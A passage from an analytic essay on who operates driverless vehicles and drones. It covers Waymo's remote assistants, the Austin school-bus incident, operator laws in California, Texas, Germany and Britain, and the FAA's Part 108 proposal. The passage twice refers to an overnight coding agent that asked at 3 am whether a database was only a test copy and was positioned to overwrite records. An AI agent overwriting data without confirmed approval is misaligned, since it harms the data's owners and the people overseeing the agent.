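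Average workload is a poor guide to staffing when one event can make hundreds of vehicles send the same question. The assistants were in much the same position as the Milford Haven operators with their 275 alarms. They could not have solved the problem by working harder, but Waymo could solve it and has since made two changes. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there need to send fewer questions.

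The outage also suggests that "advice" is too weak a word, since a driver can ignore advice and carry on. A vehicle that waits at a junction until somebody confirms that it may go needs approval, which puts it at Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### California's rules for remote staff

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules on autonomous vehicles in April 2026, published in its *Order to Adopt*. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department rewrote its definitions of remote assistant and remote driver to match SAE's J3016 after companies objected to its draft. Under the final wording, a remote assistant can also give a vehicle revised goals or alert it that it needs to fall back to a safe stop.

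For companies testing vehicles, the two jobs carry different requirements:

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid now | Valid now and for the three years before the application |
| Driving record | No set standard | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| State permit | None | An individual remote driver permit |
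| Training | Certified by the company for each type of request | Certified by the company for each type of driving task |
| Power to stop the vehicle | Required | Required |

The rules require a remote assistant to have a valid licence but don't specify that it must be American, so a Philippine licence would apparently be enough.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the idea that an assistant only advises. A company must enable its assistants to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop in its path, and either move it as an emergency official directs or let the official move it. Since July 2026, companies seeking or renewing a permit to test light vehicles without a driver have also had to certify that remote staff will answer an emergency line within 30 seconds.

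Emergency crews have good reason to want this. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer at the scene of a shooting in Austin had to get into a stopped Waymo and drive it out of the way. But a person who can halt a vehicle has some control over it, even if they never do so.

### Is it advice?

Waymo has a reasonable case that its remote assistants aren't driving. They don't steer or brake, they connect when the software requests help, and the software can override them. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice. Changing Lanes compares the assistants to air traffic controllers, who don't fly the planes. The comparison doesn't help Waymo much, because a controller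 can cause a disaster by wrongly telling a pilot that a runway is clear.

The software's ability to overrule bad advice is also a better safeguard for some answers than for others. If an assistant suggests a path around a parked lorry, the software can check the path against its sensor data and reject it if it would hit a cyclist. In Austin, the question was whether the bus's signals were active. If the software's own reading of the signals was uncertain, it had little basis for rejecting the reply. Markey's report treats the incident as a reason to doubt that vehicles ignore dangerous advice. It seems more accurate to conclude that the software may be good at rejecting unsafe paths and still accept a false statement of fact.

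California's definitions don't settle whether a remote assistant counts as a driver, because they have the same problem as J3016 with classifying objects. Read literally, they would require a remote driver's permit for anyone who decides in real time whether a bus's signals are active. The department can't have meant this, because the rules allow assistants to give information.

The assistant in Michigan does not easily qualify as the operator under any of the four tests. The assistant had not sent the vehicle out and had no duty to watch it. The control test comes closest, because a "Yes" would presumably have kept the vehicle where it was, but answering one factual question is a small part of driving. The organisation test points clearly to Waymo, which owns the vehicle, designed the software that sent the question, and chose and trained the people who answer.

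In its account, the NTSB says in one place that Waymo operated the vehicle and in another that Waymo's automated driving system did. Nuro, in its letter to Markey, calls its software "the only driver and operator" of its driverless vehicles. Software can't pay a fine, so a person or company still has to answer for what it does, and states differ on who receives the citation.

### The duty to answer carefully

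A person can owe a duty of care without being the operator. Someone who stands behind a reversing lorry and shouts "all clear" isn't driving it, but they should still look first, because the driver will rely on them and anyone behind the lorry could be hurt. The assistant in Michigan was in a similar position. The stopped vehicle was likely to act on the assistant's reply, and the children at the bus couldn't know that the vehicle's next move depended on someone in another state.

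Under this duty, the assistant should look at what the question is about, report only what the picture shows, and say so when the picture doesn't show enough. Other drivers' behaviour is poor evidence that a bus's signals are off, though the four cars that had just driven past the bus may have given that impression.

The assistant should also consider which mistake would be worse. A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. If, for illustration, a wrong "No" is 1,000 times as bad, the assistant should answer "No" only when more than 99.9% sure that the signals are off.

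The duty is also limited to the answer and any danger the assistant notices while connected. It doesn't cover what the vehicle does at other times, because nobody has asked the assistant to watch it. An assistant who was busy with another vehicle when the bus pulled up would have had no duty to those children.

The overnight coding agent asked the same kind of question at 3 am when it asked whether a database was only a test copy. If the developer had woken up and typed "yes" without checking, they would have supplied the information that made overwriting the records seem harmless. They would have owed it to the other company to check properly or say they didn't know.

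Careful answers also depend on Waymo's prompts and procedures. The Austin prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have meant either that it was some other kind of bus or that its lights were off. A prompt that asked only "Are the stop arms out?" would be harder to misread, and it should include a "can't tell" option. Waymo could also require a second assistant to agree before a vehicle that has stopped for a school bus moves off. This would take a few more seconds and require some extra staff.

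Waymo rates its assistants partly on how quickly they handle requests, which is a questionable incentive when a vehicle is already stopped safely and a wrong answer could hurt someone. It also says it immediately decertifies an assistant who makes a mistake until they complete remedial training. Retraining that assistant is sensible, but it won't stop others from misreading the same prompt.

Waymo also decides whether its vehicles should be on the road. According to Koopman, the Austin school district asked the company to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused. He suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. By January Waymo had recalled its software over this behaviour, so it knew far more about the risk than an assistant looking at one bus for a few seconds.

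## Who operates a vehicle with no driver: four laws compared

In September 2025, a self-driving Waymo made an illegal U-turn at a traffic light in San Bruno, California, in front of police officers, who had no driver to ticket. The Miami Herald reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later wrote a rule to close this "gap in how moving violations are handled".

Suppose the car was carrying a passenger who had summoned it by phone, an employee had put it into service at a depot that morning, and remote assistants were on call. Four laws differ on who was operating the car, who was responsible for the U-turn, and what duties any human still had.

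| Law | Operator of the trip | Who answers for the U-turn | Duties left to a natural person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Whoever causes the technology to engage | The manufacturer, which receives a notice with no set penalty | None for the passenger; remote staff must be able to stop the vehicle |
| Texas | The automated driving system | The company holding the state permit or, without a permit, the vehicle's owner | Very few; a support specialist must be reachable |
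| Germany | No such role; a "keeper" runs the vehicle and a "technical supervisor" oversees it | The keeper or supervisor, but only for failing in their own duties | The supervisor must assess manoeuvres, switch the system off when necessary and contact passengers after a safety stop |
| Great Britain (not yet fully in force) | A licensed company | The company that answers for the driving system, or the licensed operator if its oversight failed | None for the passenger |

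### California: whoever engages the technology

Under California law, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. In the San Bruno example, this could be the employee at the depot or Waymo. The Legislature wrote "person", which includes companies in the state's Vehicle Code. The DMV uses "natural person" in its rules for roles that only a human can fill.

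It is more sensible to treat Waymo as the operator than the employee who starts the cars. Otherwise, an employee who starts 50 cars in a morning would be operating all 50 at once, even long after going home. If a scheduling program starts them, the company is the only plausible operator. But the definition doesn't require this reading, and an employee would have good reason to want it made explicit.

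The California DMV garbles the definition of "operator" in its public glossary. It writes that if there is no person in the driver's seat, "this causes the autonomous technology ...", which literally means that the empty seat engages the technology.

The California DMV's 2026 rules define a passenger as an occupant who has no role in operating the vehicle while the autonomous technology is engaged. A passenger may summon the vehicle or enter a destination, but does not engage the technology, monitor the vehicle or drive it. Choosing a destination therefore does not count as operating the vehicle, which matches SAE's exclusion of route and destination choices from the driving task.

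Somebody who engages the technology isn't a passenger under this definition, so the line between passenger and operator is thinner than it looks. If a robotaxi passenger taps "start" on a screen, the company could argue that the technology was already engaged when the car arrived. The owner of a private driverless car would find that harder to argue. An owner who climbs into the back and tells the car to set off has probably caused the technology to engage, and would be its operator even if they then fell asleep.

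A test driver has a much more demanding role. California's rules define one as a natural person who sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle and holds the right class of licence. They must watch the road, supervise the vehicle and its driving system, and be able to take over immediately. This role combines the supervision test with the strict version of the control test, and it matches Rafaela Vasquez's job in Arizona. Yet the same rules reserve the word "driver" for a person in physical control when the vehicle is not driving itself, so a test driver watching the software drive is an operator under the statute but not a "driver" under the rules.

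The older term "remote operator" in the DMV's glossary covered someone who engaged and monitored a vehicle from outside the driver's seat, and who might also be able to drive it. The 2026 rules divide remote work into remote driving, remote assistance, customer support and dispatching. This is an improvement because one person rarely does all four, but only dispatching comes close to what the statute means by operating.

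### A notice to the manufacturer

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law has been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*. The notice goes to the manufacturer, a term that includes companies installing driving technology in cars made by others. The statutory operator doesn't receive the notice unless the operator is also the manufacturer.

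Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer issuing a notice of noncompliance leaves it with the vehicle's registration papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The officer may first tell a remote worker that the notice is coming. The manufacturer has 72 hours from receipt to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the incident for priority review because the driving seemed to put others at risk of injury. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

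These notices are less like traffic tickets than the DMV suggests. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes them as letting police "cite AV companies for moving violations". According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, a notice carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV may do after receiving one. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on the company to report itself. Under the statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest the notice.

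The law treats parking differently. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, and that the company had to pay $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. Waymo therefore pays when one of its cars parks illegally, but only has to handle paperwork when one makes an illegal U-turn, which is more likely to hurt someone. This difference is hard to defend on safety grounds. It probably survives because a parking ticket can go to a vehicle's owner without anyone asking who was driving.

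California's main sanction is its power over permits. Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it slow to act. When Cruise vehicles blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet. In October a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the company lost its permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash to officials.

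The DMV can now limit a company's fleet, hours, area or types of road, or require a test driver on board. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department used this power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, after three of them entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing the traffic. Waymo points out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. To return to the freeways, it must show that its vehicles can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Meanwhile, it plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

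No individual operator could have lifted that ban by driving more carefully, because the fault was in how the vehicles responded to construction zones, which only the company can change. The ban therefore applied to the right party, even though it did not depend on the statute's definition of "operator".

IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 1246, will allow penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Staffing requirements follow in 2028. Before the bill became law, the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* described its terms. Companies would pay the fines to local governments, remote drivers would have to be based in the United States, and first responders would get a contact who can come to the scene.

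### Texas: the software is the operator

Texas started in 2017 with a law close to the organisation test. It counted the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, whether or not the owner was in the vehicle, but "solely" for judging compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. The law also treated the system as licensed to operate the vehicle, so the system did not have to pass a driving test.

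The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, replaced this with a shorter rule. When the automated driving system is engaged, it "is the operator of the vehicle". Any traffic citation goes to the holder of the state's authorisation, or to the vehicle's owner if it isn't running under one. If a Waymo car made a U-turn in Texas like the one in San Bruno, the software would be the operator and Waymo would get the ticket.

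The change also affected who gets the ticket in some cases. Under the 2017 law, it went to the owner of the driving *system*, which could have been a software company that kept the rights to its product. Now it goes to the owner of the *vehicle*. A robotaxi company usually owns both, but a family that buys a driverless car may own only the car, and it would receive the ticket for a mistake in software it can't inspect or change.

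The text also leaves a gap at Level 3. The rule that makes the system the operator covers SAE Levels 3 to 5, but the rule on citations covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. If a Level 3 car speeds with its system engaged, this section of the statute doesn't specify who gets the ticket. The person in the driver's seat is the obvious candidate, but the statute treats the software as the operator.

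The Texas Act says in one section that software operates the vehicle, but it also applies the verb to companies. The next section bars any "person", including a company, from operating driverless vehicles commercially without authorisation, and makes each day of doing so a separate criminal offence. *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a Texas Department of Motor Vehicles handout for police, goes further. Eight months after the Act took effect, it describes the operator as the "entity or person who causes the Automated Driving System to engage".

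The handout uses the engagement test, which contradicts the statute. It is mainly about permits, which a company must hold, so the department may have meant the permit holder. The mistake would usually be harmless, because the company that starts a robotaxi also holds the permit. But if a contractor starts the vehicles at a depot on the company's behalf, an officer using the handout could name the contractor, who is neither the operator under the Act nor the party who should get the ticket.

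Texas law leaves individuals few duties. Nobody needs a driving licence while the system is engaged. After a collision, the duties that Texas places on drivers fall to the vehicle, to a person acting on its behalf or to any human driver. A company carrying goods or passengers without a driver must give the state a plan with instructions for emergency crews on how to reach a "fleet support specialist" whenever the vehicle is running. The Act defines a human driver as someone *in* the vehicle, so an employee steering it from an office would not count as one.

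Texas can fine the company more easily than California can, but cannot restrict it as easily. Texas cities cannot regulate driverless vehicles, so Austin could not have ordered Waymo off the roads during school drop-off and pickup. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the department is unlikely to act against a permit unless a vehicle's operation could cause serious injury or death. Even then, it must first give the company time to fix the problem. If the company challenges the final decision and no hearing is held in time, the company automatically gets its permit back. California based its freeway ban on a similar level of danger, but its rules let the DMV restrict a company before an investigation is complete.

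### Germany: a person who can say no

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, divides the duties of operating a driverless vehicle among the manufacturer, the *keeper* (*Halter*) and the *technical supervisor* (*Technische Aufsicht*), and calls none of them the operator. The keeper is whoever has the use of the vehicle on their own account and decides how it is used, which for a robotaxi would normally be the company running the service. The Act defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is running and approve manoeuvres for it.

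A vehicle in this category must be able to drive within an approved area without the supervisor constantly monitoring it. Suppose a lorry blocks its lane and the only way past is across a solid white line. Crossing the line would break a traffic rule, so the vehicle must stop safely on its own. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and supplies the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides, and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and stay stopped.

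The supervisor's duties follow from those powers:

- They must assess a proposed manoeuvre and approve it if the data allow a judgement and it would not endanger traffic.
- They must deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
- They must evaluate the vehicle's reports on its own condition and take any safety measures required.
- They must contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle makes a safety stop, and do whatever road safety requires.

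Most of these duties begin with a signal, so the German supervisor is more like the refinery operator with an alarm screen than Uber's test driver. The supervisor also resembles Waymo's remote assistants, except that a statute requires the supervisor to assess before approving, so the law expects them to have enough data before letting a vehicle proceed.

The keeper has to maintain the vehicle's systems, make sure somebody performs the supervisor's tasks, and arrange for compliance with traffic rules that aren't addressed to a driver. A company can't satisfy this by listing a technical supervisor on a duty roster if nobody does the job. In the overnight coding run, a rule like Germany's would have made the agent wait at 3 am.

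German traffic fines generally depend on intention or negligence, and software has neither. If the supervisor approved a dangerous U-turn without looking, or the keeper neglected a sensor, that person could face a penalty for the failure. If a well-maintained vehicle made the U-turn on its own, there may be nobody to fine, although the authorities can still take action over the vehicle's operating approval.

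The keeper must pay compensation for injuries caused by the vehicle's operation, regardless of fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one event, twice the limit for an ordinary car. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. An injured person can also sue the supervisor but must prove that the supervisor was at fault, whereas German law presumes a driver's fault. The manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. A pedestrian hit during the U-turn could therefore claim compensation even if nobody had committed an offence.

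Germany had earlier used the engagement test for cars with a person at the wheel. Under a 2017 amendment, the driver of a highly automated car includes whoever activates the system and uses it to control the car, even if they aren't steering. That works because the same person stays in the seat and must take over when prompted. Once the seat is empty, the person who activated the system may not be able to help later, so the 2021 law wisely gave the job to someone who can monitor the car on a screen and order it to stop.

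### Great Britain: the user-in-charge and the licensed operator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, first distinguishes trips that need a person who could drive from trips that do not. If a trip needs such a person, they are the *user-in-charge*. They must be in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but not controlling it, while an authorised driving feature of the relevant type is engaged. Neither a passenger in the back of a robotaxi nor a remote assistant in another city is a user-in-charge.

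The user-in-charge has an immunity that California's operator lacks. They commit no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. If the feature runs a red light while they are reading, prosecutors can't treat them as the driver who ran it. The immunity ends if the vehicle asks them to take over and they haven't done so by the end of a set transition period, after which they are responsible for the driving like any other driver.

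They also keep the duties that don't depend on steering. They must be licensed, sober and fit to drive, and they remain responsible for insurance, the vehicle's condition and children's seat belts. This division is fair because a person can check a tyre or stay sober before a trip but can't prevent an error by a system they have been told they don't need to watch.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is controlling it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Uber's car in Tempe would have failed this test. A company can't claim the benefits of self-driving status while relying on an employee's constant attention to keep the vehicle safe.

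A trip with no user-in-charge needs a *licensed operator*, and here "operator" does mean a company with duties. It must oversee the trip, including detecting and responding to problems. The *authorised self-driving entity* is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. One company may hold both roles. In San Bruno, Waymo would probably have held both, and the U-turn would have concerned it mainly as the self-driving entity, because the fault was in the driving and not in the oversight.

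Regulators can fine either company, order it to correct a problem or compensate those affected, or suspend or withdraw its permission. The Act also makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or withhold safety information from them, and senior managers can be prosecuted as well as the company. A dispute like the one over Cruise's account of its crash could therefore become a criminal case in Britain, against people who had a real choice about what to disclose. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays crash victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

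Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of this has yet to be implemented because the authorisation and licensing schemes depend on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government set a target of full implementation in the second half of 2027, and planned small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. A person in the driver's seat in Britain can't rely on the immunity until the provisions creating it take effect.

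### Why give the title to software?

Texas chose an operator that can't pay a fine, hold a licence or appear in court, and its lawmakers left little explanation. The statement of purpose that opens the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) is about safety equipment in lorries and whether using it turns contractors into employees. The statement doesn't mention driverless cars, so the reasons for the new definition have to be inferred from its effects.

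The main use of treating the software as the operator is to keep old traffic rules working. Those rules require a driver or an operator to stop at red lights, signal and give way. If a vehicle has no operator, it is unclear whether anyone has broken the rule. If the operator is the employee who started the car at the depot, a court has to ask whether someone ten miles away signalled before turning. If the software is the operator, the court only has to ask how the vehicle moved, which is what the rule was meant to govern. The citation clause then determines who pays for a violation.

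The Texas rule also protects people with little influence over the driving. Under California's wording, a prosecutor looking for an individual to charge could at least argue that the depot employee was the operator. Texas rules out that argument for a Level 4 trip, which makes the employee less likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Texas could have had most of these advantages by making the permit holder the operator and judging the vehicle's conduct as if a person had driven it. Britain has done something similar. When the operator is not the party held liable, every duty needs its own provision naming someone who can perform it. Texas wrote one for citations and another for collisions, but none for the Level 3 car, and other laws that mention an "operator" may contain duties nobody thought to reassign. The 2017 definition applied "solely" to traffic and motor vehicle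 laws, which limited the problem. The 2025 definition says "including" those laws, so it could reach other laws too.

The public may also take "the software was the operator" to mean that the software was responsible for a crash, although the Texas provision determines only how to judge the driving and where to send the ticket. No traffic citation covers the company's decisions about which software to use and on which streets and at what hours to run it. Those decisions may get less attention than they should if lawyers and reporters start by treating the software, which made none of them, as the operator.

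A ticket doesn't affect a company the way it affects a person. A motorist pays a fine and, after enough violations, loses their licence. A large company can treat thousands of small fines as a running cost. Judging the software by its total number of violations would be unfair, though, because one system drives so many miles. According to the California State Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. An ordinary motorist driving 12,000 miles a year would need more than 5,000 years to cover that distance, and would also get a fair number of tickets.

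A better substitute for licence points would be to restrict a fleet once its rate of violations per million miles passes a published limit. California already has most of what this requires. Its notices record violations, its new reporting rules require mileage, and the DMV can restrict a fleet without shutting it down. But the DMV would have to receive the notices from the police as well as from the company, and publish the limit in advance.

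## Drones: from one pilot per aircraft to a responsible organisation

California and Texas have to fit driverless cars into laws written for drivers. Aviation regulators have a similar problem, because flying rules assume a pilot, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, has proposed allowing many drone flights without one. The meaning of "operator" has also changed. In 2015 the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* proposed rules for small drones and the "certification of their operators", meaning the people at the controls. The 2016 final rule called those people remote pilots. In the FAA's August 2025 proposal for long-distance flights, the operator is usually a company.

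### One pilot, one aircraft

The 2016 rule, known as Part 107, still covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds. Every flight has a *remote pilot in command*, who is "directly responsible for" the operation and is its "final authority". The pilot holds an FAA certificate, checks the drone and its surroundings before take-off, and must make sure the drone would pose no undue hazard if it went out of control. A beginner may hold the controller, but only if the pilot supervises directly and can take over immediately.

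The pilot must also be able to see the drone without binoculars for the whole flight, although an observer can do the watching. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* bars anyone from acting as pilot or observer for more than one drone at a time.

Under Part 107, the control test and the supervision test therefore nearly always identify the same person, and the engagement test usually does too. If a drone hits a window, the investigator can start with the person who was nearby watching it fly.

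Companies can apply for waivers to fly drones out of sight or to fly several at once, but this can take a lot of paperwork. Pilot Institute, a drone pilot training company, describes a pipeline business with 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections going.

### Twenty drones and one pair of eyes

Suppose a delivery company has 20 drones in the air and one employee at a screen. If the employee looks at each drone for three seconds, they return to the first after a minute. At 60 mph, that drone has flown nearly a mile since they last looked. The employee can't be its pilot in the Part 107 sense, so the drone has to hold its course, avoid obstacles and cope with faults by itself.

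Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can handle. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this number *fan-out*, and it depends on how long a machine can work alone and how much attention it then needs:

fan-out = (time alone + time needing attention) ÷ time needing attention

A drone that flies alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10. If better software cuts the attention needed to 30 seconds, the fan-out rises to 19.

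The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If a sudden storm causes ten drones to need help at once, and each needs a minute, the last one waits nine minutes while its battery runs down.

### Three roles and no pilot

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would allow routine drone flights beyond the visual line of sight, at or below 400 feet, for purposes such as parcel delivery, farming and surveying (FAA, 2025). Some of the drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds. A company would need a permit for lower-risk work, or an operating certificate for higher-risk work such as flying larger fleets or heavier aircraft.

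The main roles below come from the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* and Pilot Institute's guide to the proposal.

| Role | What they would do | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, usually a company | Hold the permit or certificate, fill the other two roles and answer for compliance | FAA approval of the area where it flies; for a certificate, also a safety management system and a training programme |
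| Operations supervisor | Hold final authority over the safety and security of all the company's drones | Suitable training, experience or expertise, as judged by the company |
| Flight coordinator | Oversee flights directly, and intervene if necessary to keep them safe | Five hours' supervised experience with the make and model, then five hours a year |

Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot certificate, but both would need security clearance from the Transportation Security Administration, which could include a fingerprint check of their criminal history. The government would leave it to the employer to judge whether a coordinator was competent.

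The proposal, as quoted by Pilot Institute, makes the supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" every drone's safety and security. Part 107 uses almost the same wording for a person watching one drone, but the FAA proposes to apply it to a manager who may be responsible for hundreds and fly none of them. That wording suits a supervisor who can ground the fleet, refuse a new route or insist on more staff. If the company's executives keep those decisions for themselves, the supervisor could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

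The proposal gives the coordinator "tactical oversight" of the flights. The drone must keep itself stable in normal and abnormal conditions, and the coordinator interacts with it through a simplified interface. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's survey of the public comments, coordinators would issue high-level commands rather than fly the aircraft directly. They could presumably tell a drone to land or turn back, but they couldn't manually steer it around a tree. They would meet the supervision test, but only the looser form of the control test.

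The proposal would let coordinators work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' continuous rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. Bainbridge reported that people can sustain visual attention for only half an hour, so 14 hours is very long for anyone who has to notice trouble by watching. A 14-hour day is more defensible if the drones raise alerts reliably and the coordinator has other work between alerts.

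### How many drones per coordinator

Under the FAA's proposal, a company could not give a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025). The FAA did not propose a single limit for everybody. Each manufacturer would state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its manual, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case.

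The permits also cap the number of active aircraft, for example at 100 for parcel delivery, 25 for surveying and 10 for farming. The caps don't specify how many people must look after a fleet, so a delivery company with 100 drones could in principle employ one coordinator per shift if the manual and the FAA allowed it.

A flexible limit is sensible because a drone inspecting a power line may need more attention than one carrying a parcel over fields. The reference to emergencies is the most important part, because a drone that waits too long for an answer has to be able to land safely on its own. Waymo's cars could stand still while they waited for answers during the San Francisco power cut.

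The manufacturer's ratio deserves some suspicion, because the manufacturer has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Its drones are cheaper to run with one coordinator for every 50 aircraft than with one for every ten. The FAA should ask for tests in which many drones need help at the same time.

### Why the FAA dropped the pilot

In the proposal, as DroneXL (2025) quotes it, the FAA argues that the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous, and that the industry now relies on technology rather than human intervention for safe flight. It says this is partly because no "responsible person" is on board to keep the flight safe.

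The absence of anyone on board is a weak reason to make an organisation responsible instead of a pilot, because Part 107 drones also carry nobody and the FAA still holds a person on the ground responsible for each one. Automation is a much stronger reason. If software makes nearly all the decisions in flight, testing the skill of the person on the ground is testing the wrong thing, because the company that chooses the software, routes and staffing has far more influence over safety.

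An accident in Arizona shows why. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit a crane about two miles from the company's distribution centre in Tolleson, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Two drones with the same software and map could easily make the same mistake, whereas two pilots would be unlikely to both miss a crane on the same day. Only the company can correct such a mistake across the fleet.

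### Should a coordinator have a licence?

Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* that the proposal drew more than a million comments. Many were hostile, and several objected to the lack of a pilot.

Pilot Institute compared the coordinator with an airline's aircraft dispatcher, who plans flights from the ground and shares responsibility for them with the captain. A dispatcher needs an FAA certificate and 200 hours of approved training, as DroneXL reports, but the proposal has no comparable test or certificate for coordinators. In AOPA's *Manned Aviation Statement of Alignment Regarding Part 108* (2025), ten aviation groups asked for standardised licences for supervisors and coordinators, or at least a defined training standard.

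Pilot Institute sells courses for drone pilots, so it has a commercial interest in certificates. DroneUp, a drone company, has less reason to want them, but it also opposes removing the remote pilot. It finds the title "Flight Coordinator" ambiguous and would prefer "Remote Operational Control Specialist", with more thorough training.

The drop in standards is smaller than the critics imply. A Part 107 pilot must pass a written test but doesn't have to log any flying hours or show an examiner that they can fly. A coordinator would at least have five supervised hours on the right model. The comparison with dispatchers is more worrying, because dispatchers also oversee several flights from a desk.

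A certificate also gives its holder some independence from the employer. A pilot who refuses to fly in bad weather can cite a qualification that the FAA granted and could take away, while a coordinator qualified only by the employer has less support for refusing when a manager wants the parcels delivered. This seems a better reason to require a licence than any doubt about coordinators' skill. Licensing would also let the FAA suspend a careless coordinator's certificate. Without that option, it would have to rely on fines or on action against the company.

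### Should a person be able to take the controls?

Other commenters told the FAA that a flight without manual control loses human intervention as a last defence. According to DLA Piper, they also warned that the rule would ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. The FAA would also stop granting new Part 107 waivers for flights out of sight, so those pilots could not carry on under the old system.

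The objection is weak for a large fleet. A coordinator of 20 drones who takes manual control of one stops watching the other 19, and a person who rarely flies by hand will probably do it badly. The objection is much stronger for an engineer who sends a single drone along a bridge and flies it by hand throughout. That engineer's work fits the Part 107 roles, except that the drone goes out of sight behind a pillar.

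A proposal published by DroneXL in September 2025 would keep most of Part 108 for autonomous fleets but also allow low-risk flights in which a certificated remote pilot stays in command and flies by hand or along a simple programmed route. The FAA could adopt this without giving up its main idea of holding a company responsible, since the case for that rests on automation and these flights involve little of it.

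### Who has to get out of the way

Pilots of crewed aircraft object most strongly to a change in who must avoid whom. At present, drones must give way to all other aircraft. Under Part 108, they would still have to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position electronically, and to all aircraft near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft without a broadcasting device would have to give way to the drone.

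That would put a duty on people who mostly couldn't perform it. AOPA (2025) cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which modelled how likely pilots were to spot small drones near airports. The chance was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those that hobbyists fly. Balloon operators, whose aircraft can hardly steer, also objected.

A pilot could keep priority by fitting a broadcasting device. AOPA supports these devices but points out that they can fail and that their signals are less reliable at low altitude. The ten groups add that the FAA has not properly specified the cheaper devices it has in mind, and that the rule might take effect before pilots can buy them.

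There is also disagreement about how often drones and crewed aircraft would meet. Drones within 50 feet of structures such as power lines would have priority over all crewed aircraft. VAI, the helicopter industry's association, reports in *Part 108* that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year that close to such structures.

Furchtgott-Roth defends the proposal in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, arguing that the FAA has built in strong safety margins and redundancy, so the risk to crewed flights is about as small as is reasonably possible. That may be true of the system as a whole, but it doesn't explain why the pilot who can't see the drone should have to give way. AOPA's alternative, that drones should detect and avoid all aircraft, would cost the drone companies more, but they are the ones adding the new traffic.

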